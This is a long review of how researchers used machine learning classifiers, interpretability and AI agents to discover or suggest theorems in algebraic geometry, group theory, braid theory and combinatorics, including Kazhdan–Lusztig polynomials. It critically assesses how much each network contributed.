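The second difference is the sum of a value's two neighbours minus twice the value itself. It is constant for any quadratic formula, so the row shows one region on the left, another in the middle and a third on the right. In the middle region, a second difference of −1 means that the formula contains −½k₁², and fitting the rest to the values gives 15 + ½k₁ − ½k₁². Repeating this for other values of k₀ leads to the full formula:

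- If k₀ and k₁ are both at least 0, h⁰ = ½(k₀ + 1)(k₀ + 2).
- If k₁ is negative and k₀ + k₁ is at least 0, h⁰ = ½(k₀ + 1)(k₀ + 2) + ½k₁(1 − k₁).
- Otherwise, h⁰ = 0.

Counting terms proves it. There are ½(k₀ + 1)(k₀ + 2) terms of degree up to k₀, and ½m(m + 1) of degree below m. Setting m = −k₁ and subtracting gives the second line.

Klaewer and Schlechter (2018), in *Machine Learning Line Bundle Cohomologies of Hypersurfaces in Toric Varieties*, automated a procedure of this kind. On a surface, their program computed third differences, which are zero inside a region and nonzero near its boundaries, and discarded the points near boundaries. A clustering algorithm then grouped the remaining points by their second differences, without any labels, and the program fitted a polynomial to each group. On one surface, two regions needed separate polynomials for even and odd inputs, such as 5m²/4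 + 2 and 5m²/4 + 7/4. Fitting a single polynomial to both gave coefficients like 1.804 and 1.249, a sign that the points belonged in separate groups.

They had first tried an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 500 units. It was 99.85% accurate on dP₃, a relative of dP₁, but only 0.1% accurate on a harder three-dimensional shape, partly because the dimensions exceeded 20 million and the answer had to be exact. The clustering method found polynomial formulas for that shape too, so one could not tell from the network's failure whether a simple rule existed.

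### Networks with the form of the answer built in

Brodie, Constantin and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Line Bundle Cohomology*, also began with ordinary networks, which got 93% to 97% of the values right on dP₁, dP₂ and dP₃. On dP₂, accuracy fell from 94% to 70% when k₀, k₁ and k₂ could go up to 15 in absolute value instead of 10. On one three-dimensional shape, a network scored 88%, slightly below the 89% it would have scored by always answering zero. Even 95% accuracy would be of little use to a physicist whose model needs 20 line bundles, since all 20 answers would be right only about a third of the time.

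They therefore designed a network with two branches. One branch calculates several polynomials in the inputs, and the other works out which region the inputs belong to and so which combination of polynomials to use. After training, they grouped inputs for which the network used nearly the same coefficients. These groups only approximated the regions, so they fitted a new polynomial to points well inside each group, then checked exactly where it gave the right values. On dP₁ this reproduced the formula above. They also obtained a formula for a surface of general type, and they knew of no earlier formula for a surface in that class.

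People had already thought to look for the regions that the network identified. *Formulae for Line Bundle Cohomology on Calabi-Yau Threefolds* (2018) found piecewise polynomial formulas by computing many values and looking for patterns by eye, then proposed extracting such formulas from trained networks.

A human derivation explained the formulas. *Index Formulae for Line Bundle Cohomology on Complex Surfaces* (2019), a companion paper by the four physicists behind the two-branch network, describes how they repeatedly rewrote formulas obtained from computed data and noticed that h⁰ always equals the index of a slightly different line bundle. The index is an alternating sum of the cohomology dimensions, h⁰ − h¹ + h² on a surface, and a standard theorem gives it as a polynomial. On dP₁, the index is the second line of the formula. The first line follows by replacing a positive k₁ with 0 before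 calculating the index. On other surfaces, the replacement involves several special curves.

They proved this for two families of surfaces. *Recent Developments in Line Bundle Cohomology and Applications to String Phenomenology* (2021) extends the explanation to further families, including toric and K3 surfaces, though some line bundles on the boundaries of regions need separate treatment. Three-dimensional shapes are harder. *Intelligent Explorations of the String Theory Landscape* (2022) reported that machine learning had played an important role in first identifying the formulas, but that the higher cohomologies of Calabi-Yau threefolds still lacked a theory.

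Brodie and colleagues also built the index rule into a network and left only the special curves for it to learn. On dP₂, its weights rounded to (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, −1), which are the three curves in the proved formula. For dP₄, they combined the weights of 24 networks to find all ten curves. The weights can be read directly as part of the rule only because people had already worked out the rest.

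### Reading a rule from the weights of a braid classifier

Lisitsa, Salles and Vernitski (2023), in *Machine learning discovers invariants of braids and flat braids*, found a rule in the weights without building its form into the network. A braid is a set of strands that cross over and under one another, and it is trivial if the strands can be untangled while their ends stay fixed. The researchers generated 8,000 braids with three strands and twelve crossings, half of them trivial. They encoded each braid as a table with a row for each strand and a column for each crossing, and entered 1 for the upper strand, −1 for the lower strand and 0 for the third.

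A network with two hidden units reached a precision between 95.7% and 99.2%, averaged over the two classes, depending on how the data was divided. With one hidden unit it reached at most 82.6%. The weights turned out to have about the same size and alternating signs, so the network was adding the entries in each row with alternating signs.

They proved that these alternating sums are invariants and that all three are zero for a trivial braid. The short proof uses the fact that any two drawings of a three-strand braid are related by two kinds of move. One inserts or removes two equal neighbouring columns, which cancel in the alternating sum. The other swaps columns two places apart, which have the same sign. As in the coset tests for permutations, checking whether a sum is zero takes two units, which may be why a second hidden unit helped so much.

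They then trained new networks only on braids that passed this test, using another encoding that recorded the position and direction of each crossing. This time the weights were all about equal, which suggested adding up the directions of the crossings. That sum is a standard invariant of braids, so the shortcut the network had learned was already known.

The two conditions together are still not sufficient. One nontrivial braid that passes both has only six crossings, and joining its ends produces the Borromean rings, three linked loops that fall apart if any one is cut. Lisitsa and colleagues showed that some nontrivial braids would still pass however many conditions of the same kind were added. This is because the number of different braids grows exponentially with the number of crossings, but the number of values that a fixed set of such sums can take grows much more slowly.

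Such braids also matter more in random samples than in a balanced dataset. Among 10,000 random braids with 50 crossings, 24 satisfied both conditions but only five were trivial.

The result is complete for flat braids, which ignore which strand is on top. A flat braid on three strands is just a way of writing a permutation of three objects as a series of swaps, and it is trivial if the strands end in their original order. Each column now has two ones, for the strands that cross. For example:

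| Crossing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strand 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strand 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strand 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After four crossings the alternating sums are −1, 1 and 0, and the strands are out of order. After all six crossings, every sum is 0 and the strands are back where they started. Lisitsa and colleagues proved that any flat braid on three strands is trivial exactly when all three sums are zero. The sums also form a complete invariant, since each of the six possible permutations gives a different list of values.

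On flat braids, a model with no hidden units had a precision of 100%. Such a simple model was enough because, in the list of six values, the alternating sum for strand 2 is 0 for the trivial permutation and 1 or 2 for the others, so a weighted sum with one threshold gives the exact answer. The model's parameters are then the same rule as the one in the theorem. The problem is easy, though, because anyone can check a flat braid by following its strands.

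### The dimension of a Fano variety

Fano varieties are positively curved shapes that serve as building blocks in algebraic geometry. Each has a quantum period, a sequence of numbers c₀, c₁, c₂, … that counts certain curves on it. Geometers conjecture that this sequence identifies the variety. If so, the sequence must also determine the variety's dimension, but nobody knew how to work out the dimension from it.

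Coates, Kasprzyk and Veneziale (2023), in *Machine learning the dimension of a Fano variety*, computed many terms of the sequence for each of 150,000 weighted projective spaces, a simple type of Fano variety, with dimensions up to 10. Since the nonzero terms seemed to grow exponentially, they fitted a straight line to log c_d for each variety and kept only the line's slope and intercept. A support vector machine trained on a tenth of these pairs predicted the dimension with 99.99% accuracy.

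They also generated 200,000 toric varieties of Picard rank two, a more complicated type. Many of the varieties' sequences oscillated at first, which made the intercepts unreliable. On about 61,000 varieties with better intercepts, a network reached 89.0% accuracy, and adding the first 100 numbers of the sequence raised this to 97.7%. An attribution method called SHAP gave the slope and intercept much higher scores than any of those 100 numbers, which suggested that the answer depends on how fast the sequence grows.

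They then proved that, for both types of variety, the nonzero numbers satisfy

log c_d ≈ Ad − ½(dimension) log d + B

for large d, where A and B depend on the variety. The dimension is therefore minus twice the coefficient of log d. The projective line provides a small example. Its nonzero numbers are c₀ = 1, c₂ = 2, c₄ = 6, c₆ = 20 and so on, the middle entries in the even-numbered rows of Pascal's triangle. These grow like 2^d divided by √d, so the coefficient of log d is −½ and the dimension is 1. For weighted projective spaces, the proof applies Stirling's approximation for factorials to a formula that geometers already had. The other case needs a version of the central limit theorem. Neither proof uses the classifiers.

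The theorem also explains why the classifiers worked so well. A straight line has no log d term, so the fitted slope and intercept shift to compensate. For d between 0 and 100,000, the best straight line through log d meets the vertical axis at about 9. Leaving out −½(dimension) log d therefore lowers the intercept by about 4.5 for each dimension, which separates varieties of different dimensions on a plot. The exact values of A and B overlap much more. When Coates and colleagues added a log d term to the fit, predictions became less accurate because the sequences approach their limiting behaviour very slowly. In practice, a classifier is still better than the theorem for finding an unknown dimension.

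Much of the discovery came before any classifier was trained. For weighted projective spaces, a plot of slope against intercept already separated the dimensions clearly. Coates and colleagues say that choosing these features was the essential step. They add that experts had known the techniques for the second proof since the late 1990s but had not found the result.

### Terminal singularities

Coates, Kasprzyk and Veneziale also studied how to recognise terminal singularities, an especially mild type of singular point, in *Machine learning detects terminal singularities* (2023). They worked with eight-dimensional toric varieties. Each variety corresponds to a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners at whole-number coordinates. The variety has only terminal singularities if the only whole-number points in the polytope are its corners and the origin.

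In two dimensions the test is easy to do by hand. The triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) passes, but the one with corners (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −1) fails because (0, 1) lies on its top edge. In eight dimensions the test takes so much computation that making ten million labelled examples took about 30 years of processor time.

The classifier received each variety as a table of 20 whole numbers between 0 and 7, from which one can construct the polytope. After training on five million examples, half of them terminal, a network with three hidden layers was 95% accurate on another five million. This accuracy surprised Coates and colleagues and suggested that a more direct test might exist. SHAP gave little help because the network seemed to use all 20 numbers equally.

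They found such a test themselves and proved that it works. It divides the polytope into simplices, which are higher-dimensional versions of triangles, and checks each for unwanted points using greatest common divisors and fractional parts of the numbers in the table. It takes 0.020 seconds per variety, compared with 0.305 seconds for the standard method. On single examples, the network is about 30 times faster than this test.

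Coates and colleagues say that the network cannot be doing anything like their algorithm, because rescaling its inputs destroyed the divisibility relations between them. The rescaling does not rule this out, since it is reversible and each input still takes at most eight values, which a network could learn to tell apart. The network's results on larger entries are better evidence that it does something else, because the algorithm works for entries of any size. The network's accuracy fell to 62% when the entries could go up to 8, 52% for entries up to 9, and 50% for entries up to 10, by which point it was calling nearly everything non-terminal.

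The network therefore contributed to the theorem only through its accuracy, which was a reason to look for a direct test. Mathematicians already had another reason, because they knew a direct test for varieties of Picard rank one, the next simpler case. Coates and colleagues believe that a simpler test than theirs remains to be found, but the evidence is again the network's speed and accuracy, and a fast function that is right 95% of the time within a limited range can exist without a fast exact rule.

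More recent work on terminal singularities uses a network to find examples instead of a formula. *Terminal Fano 4-fold Hypersurfaces via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Truter, 2026) describes a search for four-dimensional Fano varieties described by six whole numbers. An exhaustive search had covered degrees up to 200, where the degree is the sum of the six numbers minus 1. Truter started from 11,617 known examples and repeatedly changed one number by 1. One search prioritized candidates near earlier successes, while another used scores from a small network that kept learning during the search.

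Together the searches found 46,992 new families above degree 200. The search without a network found most of them, but the search with one found an average of 79 isolated families per run that the other missed. An exact procedure certified every family, so a bad score from the network could waste time but not produce a false result.

### Simple groups and the parity of their generators

A group is simple if its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity. Simple groups are building blocks for other finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. For *Learning Algebraic Structures* (2019), researchers trained a classifier on the multiplication tables of 602 small groups, 20 of which were simple. They shuffled the rows and columns to create more examples and padded each table with zeros to 70 by 70. *Learning to be Simple* (He, Jejjala and colleagues, 2023) later gave the accuracy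 as 99% and described a resulting "proto-conjecture" that simple and non-simple groups occupy separate regions in the space of tables.

A less interesting explanation may be that the classifier uses the zeros to find the group's size and checks whether it is prime. Every group of prime size is simple, and 19 of the 20 simple groups in the data have prime size; the other has 60 elements. If the 20 groups are equally common among the simple examples, a classifier that only checks for prime size is right about 97.5% of the time on balanced data. But it would misclassify the infinitely many larger simple groups whose sizes are not prime.

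He and colleagues wanted to know whether the separation was an artefact of the tables. They described each group by two permutations of n objects that generate it, meaning that their combinations produce every element. Networks given these permutations as matrices reached 89%, 96% and 96% accuracy for n = 5, 6 and 7.

They then replaced each matrix with its trace (the number of objects left in place) and its determinant, which is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Given these and whether the group was commutative, a network trained on 1,000 examples correctly classified about 97% of simple groups and 86% of the others. He and colleagues took this as a hint that simplicity depends on the traces and determinants of the generators. They noticed in their data that neither generator of a simple group seemed to leave exactly n − 2 or n − 4 objects in place. They turned the hint into a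 conjecture about generators and proved it.

The observation about n − 4 needs a further condition. For example, one permutation of five objects swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 1. Together they generate the simple group with 60 elements, although the first leaves 5 − 4 = 1 object in place.

The part about n − 2 follows from parity. A permutation that leaves exactly n − 2 objects in place swaps the other two, so it is odd. If a group contains an odd permutation, its even permutations form a normal subgroup with half as many elements, so the group cannot be simple unless it has only two elements. Two different generators, neither the identity, always produce more than two elements, so a simple group in this dataset never has an odd generator.

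This known shortcut can explain much of the networks' accuracy. A rule that classifies a group as simple exactly when both generators are even never misses a simple group, and is wrong only about non-simple groups with two even generators. Over all possible pairs, its balanced accuracy is 95.5% for n = 5 and 97.0% for n = 6, higher than the networks' 89% and 96%. The networks may also have used other features, but their accuracy can be explained without an undiscovered property of simple groups.

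### Accurate models that led to no theorem

In each of these problems, the researchers already had an explicit rule, which they had used to compute the labels. They hoped that a classifier's accuracy was a sign of another rule that was shorter or used different information. High accuracy is good evidence of such a rule only if accurate classifiers are much more common when one exists than when none does. Known shortcuts and dataset artefacts can also produce high accuracy, as the two studies of simple groups illustrate.

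Judging how well a classifier's accuracy predicts a theorem requires counting the accurate classifiers that didn't lead to one. None of these papers includes such a count, and mathematicians have much less reason to write a paper about a project that produces only an accurate classifier. The same five published successes could come from six accurate classifiers, which would make accuracy an excellent guide, or from 500, which would make it a poor one.

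Lisitsa and colleagues are unusual in describing their failures. They trained networks to recognise which tables of zeros and ones correspond to real flat braids. The networks learned this surprisingly well, but the researchers could not draw a conjecture from the weights. Their experiments on flat braids with four strands also gave them nothing to try to prove. The alternating sums could not have worked there, because four strands allow an additional move that changes the sums. Bujanović and colleagues also reported finding no formula for their learned weights for elliptic curves.

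A fair comparison would also include researchers who looked for patterns in the same data without a classifier. The cohomology formulas came partly from such work, and a plot might have been enough to reveal the dimension of a Fano variety. Halverson argues that AI agents have reduced the work that all these techniques require, which will make it easier to train many classifiers and report only the successes. It would also make the missing count practical to obtain, if researchers listed the classifiers they planned to train and recorded each result.

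## Combinatorics: theorems drawn from a network's inner workings

In most of the algebra and geometry projects, a network's accuracy gave researchers a reason to look for a rule, but its weights and activity did little to help them find one. In each of three combinatorics projects, however, researchers used attention, internal activity or attribution scores to find a statement they could prove.

### A map between Dyck paths

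A Dyck path of semilength n consists of n up steps and n down steps and never goes below its starting height. It can be written as a word such as 110100, with 1 for up and 0 for down. There are five Dyck paths of semilength 3 and 742,900 of semilength 13.

The area sequence of such a path records the height just before each up step, so for 110100 it is 0, 1, 1. The area is the sum of the sequence, here 2. Another measure, dinv, counts the pairs of entries that are equal or in which the earlier entry is larger by 1. The two 1s are the only such pair here, so dinv is 1.

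A third measure, the bounce, is defined by the route of a ball. If each up step is drawn as a step north and each down step as a step east, the path runs from corner to corner of an n-by-n grid, above the diagonal. The ball starts at the bottom-left corner heading north, turns east where the path does, turns north again at the diagonal, and repeats this until it reaches the top-right corner. Each time it meets the diagonal at a point (j, j) on the way, the bounce increases by n − j.

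The zeta map sends each path to another one. The area of the new path equals the dinv of the old one, and its bounce equals the old area. For semilength 3:

| Path | Area sequence | Dinv (area of image) | Area (bounce of image) | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 3 | 101010 |
| 110100 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 101100 |
| 110010 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 110100 |
| 101100 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 110010 |
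| 101010 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 111000 |

The zeta map matters because it explains why two formulas for the q,t-Catalan numbers, a family of polynomials, always agree. Both formulas add up one term for each path, but one uses the path's area and bounce, while the other uses its dinv and area. For semilength 3, both give q³ + q²t + qt + qt² + t³.

An older algorithm computes the image from the area sequence. It goes through the sequence once for each k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, writing 0 for every entry equal to k − 1 and 1 for every entry equal to k. For the sequence 0, 1, 1, the passes produce 1, then 011, then 00, which together make 101100.

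### Inside a one-layer transformer

Huang, Jackson and Lee trained transformers on this map to see whether they could extract an algorithm from one. They reported the work in *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025) and published a fuller analysis in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Transformers with four encoder and four decoder layers were over 99% accurate for semilengths 11 to 16. The researchers then trained a smaller model on paths of semilength 13, with one encoder layer, one decoder layer, one attention head and 339,716 parameters. It was still right on almost every path.

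This network is too small to store the map as a table. Recording an arbitrary pairing of 742,900 paths takes about 13.4 million bits, and the network's 339,716 parameters, at 32 bits each, hold only 10.9 million bits. The network must therefore use some structure in the map.

The encoder reads the whole input path and computes a list of numbers for each position. The decoder then writes the output one step at a time. For each output step, its cross-attention gives every input position a weight, which determines how much the decoder draws on that position. Huang and colleagues noticed three patterns in these weights, which they describe using the level of a position, meaning the path's height just after the step at that position.

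- When the decoder wrote its first step, the weight was concentrated on positions at high levels.
- Positions with up steps received no weight at any stage.
- The weight often moved from one down step to the next position, if that was also a down step and therefore one level lower.

To test the second pattern, they blocked all cross-attention to up steps. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% in the 2025 experiments, so the decoder depends little on direct attention to up steps. This does not narrow down the algorithm much, because the positions of the down steps determine the whole path, and almost any procedure could work from them. The encoder can also mix information about up steps into its representations of the down steps, and this ablation does not remove that information.

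They also trained a linear probe to read each position's level from the encoder's numbers, and it was 84% accurate. Guessing the most common level at each position, which requires no knowledge of the particular path, is right about 56% of the time over all Dyck paths of semilength 13. The probe did much better, so the encoder represents levels to some extent. But 84% accuracy means about four wrong levels per path, while the network gets nearly every complete path right. Either the network also holds the levels in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or it doesn't rely on exact levels.

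### The scaffolding algorithm

From these observations, Huang and colleagues devised an algorithm that they call the scaffolding map. It starts from the peaks, which are up steps followed by a down step, and works downwards with a set of moving pointers. Beginning at the level of the highest peak, it repeats the following steps:

1. Collect the peaks at the current level and the positions of all pointers.
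2. Go through these positions from right to left and copy the step at each one to the output.
3. Move each pointer that is on a down step one place to the right, and each pointer on an up step one place to the left. Remove the pointer if it lands on the other kind of step or leaves the path.
4. For each peak at the current level, put a new pointer on the down step to its right, and another on the position to its left if that is an up step.
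5. Go down one level.

The path 110100 has levels 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 and peaks at positions 2 and 4, both at level 2. The algorithm runs as follows:

| Level | Positions, right to left | Steps copied | Pointers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, 3, 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | none |

After level 1, the pointer at 5 moves to 6. The pointer at 3 would land on an up step and the pointer at 1 would leave the path, so both disappear. The output is 110010. Reading it backwards and swapping 0s and 1s gives 101100, which is the image listed in the table of the zeta map.

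Huang and colleagues proved that, for every semilength, the scaffolding map equals the zeta map followed by the same reversal and swap. The reversal arises because the software that produced the training data draws the bounce path in the opposite direction. Their proof shows that the new algorithm and the older one, which is based on area sequences, produce the same symbols in the same order at each level.

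The algorithm is equivalent to a simpler rule: for each level from the highest to the lowest, copy all the steps at that level from right to left. This is because each time a pointer moves away from its peak, its level drops by one, as does the current level. Every step of the path lies on a slope up to or down from a peak, so the pointers and peaks together cover exactly the positions at the current level.

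The algorithm is less novel than its peaks and pointers suggest, because mathematicians already had sweep maps, which also compute the zeta map by reading a path's steps in order of level. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and say that the main difference is their use of the symmetry around peaks. They added a way to find the positions at each level by moving outwards from the peaks.

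It is much less certain that the network finds them in this way than that the theorem is true. Huang and colleagues describe the network as a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm and accept that attention patterns alone don't prove a mechanism. The algorithm starts from peaks, which are up steps, while the decoder performs almost as well without access to any of them. Networks trained from different random starting points also found different solutions. A closer test would compare the most heavily weighted position at each output step with the position the algorithm reads. Even a perfect match, though, could not distinguish the scaffolding map from a plain sweep by level, since both read the same positions in the same order.

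### Sorting quivers by mutation

A quiver is a set of points joined by arrows. Mutating it at a point v first adds an arrow a → b for every pair of arrows a → v → b, then reverses every arrow that touches v, and finally cancels pairs of arrows that run in opposite directions between the same two points. Mutations are central to the theory of cluster algebras, which has connections to geometry and physics.

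For example, mutating the square 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1 at 1 adds an arrow 4 → 2, because of the path 4 → 1 → 2, and reverses the two arrows at 1. This gives two triangles that share the arrow 4 → 2. Mutating again at 4 adds arrows 3 → 2 and 1 → 2, which cancel the existing 2 → 3 and 2 → 1, and reverses the three arrows at 4. This leaves 2 → 4, 4 → 3 and 4 → 1, which form a star with three arms.

Two quivers belong to the same mutation class if some sequence of mutations turns one into the other. Finding such a sequence by trial and error can take a long time, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A criterion that a person can check by looking at the quiver avoids the search. Such a criterion already existed for type A, the class that contains a simple chain of points. It requires, among other conditions, that the quiver have no cycles except triangles whose arrows all run the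 same way round. The square fails this condition, so no sequence of mutations can turn it into a chain.

Type D is the class of a chain with a fork at one end, and its smallest example is the star with three arms. A criterion for type D was also known. Each quiver of this type contains one of four patterns, to which pieces of type A may be attached. Three of the patterns appear in the example above: the fork, the two triangles that share an arrow, and the square. The fourth is an oriented cycle with triangles along its sides.

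Jesse He, Helen Jenne and colleagues (2025), in *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, trained a graph neural network to predict a quiver's mutation type. Such a network keeps a list of numbers for each point and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring points, so it is well suited to detecting local patterns. They then used an attribution method to find the arrows on which each prediction depended most. In type D quivers, these arrows tended to form the patterns in the known criterion. The network's internal activity also separated quivers with different patterns, although all of them were labelled only "type D" in training.

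This gave the researchers some confidence in using the same tools on affine type D, the class containing a chain with a fork at both ends. Many of these quivers have one type D pattern at each end. The rest formed clusters in the network's internal activity. The researchers examined the quivers in each cluster and found the remaining patterns needed for a complete list.

Proving that such a list is complete requires showing that mutating any quiver on the list at any point gives another quiver on the list, and that each quiver on the list can be turned into the standard diagram by a sequence of mutations. The researchers proved their criterion for quivers of every size, without relying on the network. They call it an independent discovery because the literature already contained a description of this class.

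The network mainly helped by sorting the examples. A computer can generate thousands of quivers in a class, but a person can study only a few, and the clusters helped people choose which ones to compare. People still had to recognise the pattern that the members of each cluster shared, with the type D criterion as a guide to the kind of pattern to expect. Simple counts of triangles and longer cycles might have sorted the quivers equally well.

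### Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

The third project addressed a harder problem, a conjecture that had been open since the 1980s. The conjecture concerns Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which are defined for pairs of permutations and are important in representation theory. If you swap two numbers in a permutation so that the larger one comes first, you move up in the Bruhat order. If a series of such swaps leads from u to v, then u, v and every permutation between them form the Bruhat interval from u to v. Its length is the number of pairs that are out of order in v minus the number in u.

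Each Bruhat interval has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial P(q). A complicated recurrence computes it, but it is hard to see from the recurrence why the polynomials have the properties they do. For instance, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, mathematicians conjectured in 1979 that the coefficients are never negative, but Ben Elias and Geordie Williamson only proved this in 2014.

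The recurrence uses the permutations themselves, but George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that any two intervals with the same order structure have the same polynomial, whichever permutations they contain. This is the combinatorial invariance conjecture.

Intervals that start at the identity permutation show how a shape can determine a coefficient. For these, the coefficient of q is the number of permutations directly below the top minus the number directly above the bottom. Two intervals of length 4 have different values:

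| Interval | Directly below the top | Directly above the bottom | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 to 3412 | 1432, 2413, 3142, 3214 | 2134, 1324, 1243 | 1 + q |
| 1234 to 2431 | 1432, 2341, 2413 | 2134, 1324, 1243 | 1 |

A diagram of the interval determines both counts, even without the permutations' names. Other intervals and higher coefficients are much harder.

### What attribution suggested in 2021

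Davies and colleagues, who also used attribution in their work on knots, trained a graph neural network to predict the coefficients from the Bruhat graph. This graph has a point for each permutation in the interval and an arrow for each upward swap. The input did not identify the permutations or the numbers each arrow swapped.

The researchers then used attribution to find the arrows that mattered most and looked up the swap that each one represented. Swaps involving the smallest or largest number were more common among these arrows than in the whole graph, and swaps of neighbouring numbers were less common. This pattern held up when they retrained the network many times. They had no reason to expect it from the usual definition, in which neighbouring swaps are important.

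Thinking about these extreme swaps led them to a way of dividing an interval. One part contains the permutations whose largest number is in the same position as in the permutation at the bottom of the interval. Removing that number turns this part into an interval of shorter permutations. The swaps that lead out of this part form hypercubes (squares, cubes and their higher-dimensional versions).

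In the interval from 123 to 321, for example, the first part consists of 123 and 213, which end in 3. From 213, one upward swap of the 3 gives 231 and the other gives 312. Both lead to 321, so the four permutations 213, 231, 312 and 321 form a square.

Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022), in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, turned this division into a formula for permutations. It adds a contribution from the smaller interval to one from the hypercubes, and for an interval of length ℓ the total is

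(q^ℓ P(1/q) − P(q))/(q − 1).

This is enough to find P(q), because its degree is always less than half the length. For instance, if ℓ = 4 and P(q) = 1 + q, the numerator is q⁴ + q³ − q − 1. The two lowest terms are −P(q), and the two highest are q⁴P(1/q).

The interval from 213 to 321 is the square. Each of the two arrows leaving 213 contributes the polynomial for the interval from its far end to 321. The square contributes q − 1 times the polynomial for the interval from its far corner to 321. These polynomials are all 1, so the total is 1 + 1 + (q − 1) = q + 1. Multiplying by q − 1 gives q² − 1, so P(q) = 1.

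The formula alone does not prove the invariance conjecture, because finding the division requires knowing where the largest number is. But one can look for divisions with the same structure in the unlabelled graph. The researchers conjectured that the formula gives the right answer for every such division. If so, anyone could compute the polynomial from the unlabelled graph, and the invariance conjecture would be true for permutations. They checked about three million intervals of permutations of up to seven objects and a sample of more than 130,000 intervals for eight or nine objects, and found no exception.

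### From partial results to an announced proof

In *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved the new conjecture for intervals that start at the identity, where earlier work had already established invariance by another method. Work continued in May 2026 with *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions*, which studies a related conjecture that would imply invariance if it held for every hypercube decomposition.

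Not all of the best partial results depended on hypercubes. In *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026), Grant Barkley, Christian Gaetz and Thomas Lam proved that the shape of an interval determines the coefficient of q. Their theorem covers all Coxeter groups, a family of groups generated by reflections that includes the groups of permutations. They also proved the full conjecture for intervals of length up to 6 in these groups.

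Another approach divides the paths through a Bruhat graph into classes. Its basic operation, the flip, replaces two consecutive arrows on a path with a matching pair between the same endpoints (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026, *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*). In the square above, a flip replaces the route from 213 to 321 through 231 with the route through 312. By September 2026, researchers had used this approach to establish invariance for intervals of permutations up to length 12. Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, then used an AI agent to restrict where a failure at length 13 could occur.

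In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of manuscripts by an internal model, one of which announced a proof of the conjecture. Libedinsky (2026), in *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities*, describes the announced proof as covering the conjecture in full generality. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof among 37 groups of results in combinatorics and notes that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification. Zeng and colleagues treat the conjecture as resolved, but Esposito and colleagues write only that the manuscript "claims to prove" it.

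It is unclear whether the proof used hypercubes. Libedinsky, and Esposito and colleagues, cite it in their introductions but do not discuss its method. The announced result covers all Coxeter groups, whereas the 2021 hypercube conjecture concerns permutations and would imply invariance only for them. The proof must therefore contain something more, which could be a generalisation of the hypercube division or an unrelated argument.

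The hypercube conjecture would still matter if invariance were proved, because knowing that two intervals of the same shape have the same polynomial does not provide a direct way to compute it from the shape. Libedinsky calls the problem of defining the polynomials directly from the interval's order still "wide open". The hypercube formula would solve it for permutations if it worked for every division. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses only the shape, for a family that includes all intervals whose bottom permutation has at most one pair out of order. Caselli and Marietti developed it without AI and consider it of interest whether or not the OpenAI proof holds up.

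### How much the networks contributed

The scaffolding map depended least on its network. The function and algorithms that read a path by level were already known, and a mathematician who sorted the steps of a few examples could have found the same rule. Huang and colleagues chose the problem partly because they could check the result, so the example demonstrates the method better than it shows that the method was necessary.

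The network saved more work in the quiver project, where its clusters reduced a large collection of examples to a few groups for people to study. But the researchers were extending a familiar kind of criterion, and the final result was already in the literature.

The attribution scores for Bruhat intervals seem to have influenced mathematicians' work the most. They highlighted a feature that the researchers had not expected and had not given the network as an input. This led to a new formula and a new conjecture, which other mathematicians are still working on.

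Even so, the scores only showed that certain swaps were unusually common. The researchers had to match arrows to swaps, recognize the hypercubes, derive the formula and guess that it might work without labels. Williamson, one of the researchers, had studied these polynomials for years, and someone with less experience might have found no use for the same scores.

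## Language-model agents that train and interpret small models

In the combinatorics projects, people chose the prediction task, examined the network and worked out what its attribution scores or clusters meant. Zeng and colleagues gave these steps to an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code. Their system, PatternMiner, is a set of written instructions for the agent: five prompts, three guides to methods and four templates for recording its work.

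### From a broad question to a conjecture

The user supplies an objective, such as finding out when a certain number is zero, and sets limits on time and computation. The agent then works through a loop:

1. Choose a narrower question that a small model can learn to answer, and a way to encode the objects.
2. Compute labelled examples with mathematical software and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a small model, which can be anything from a single if-then test to a transformer, and compare it with a naive baseline.
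4. Interpret the model. For trees and linear models, the agent examines thresholds and weights. For neural networks, it uses probes and activation patching.
5. State a conjecture and compare it with the literature.
6. Search for counterexamples. If there are any, use them to revise the conjecture or train another model.

The agent can attempt a proof at any point, and a separate review then looks for errors in it.

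In one run of the loop, the agent trained a set of 200 small decision trees to predict which Kronecker coefficients are zero. Each coefficient is determined by three partitions of the same number, where a partition is a way of writing the number as a sum, such as 2 + 1 for 3. The trees were 89.1% accurate on partitions larger than those in the training data, and they relied mostly on the largest number in each partition.

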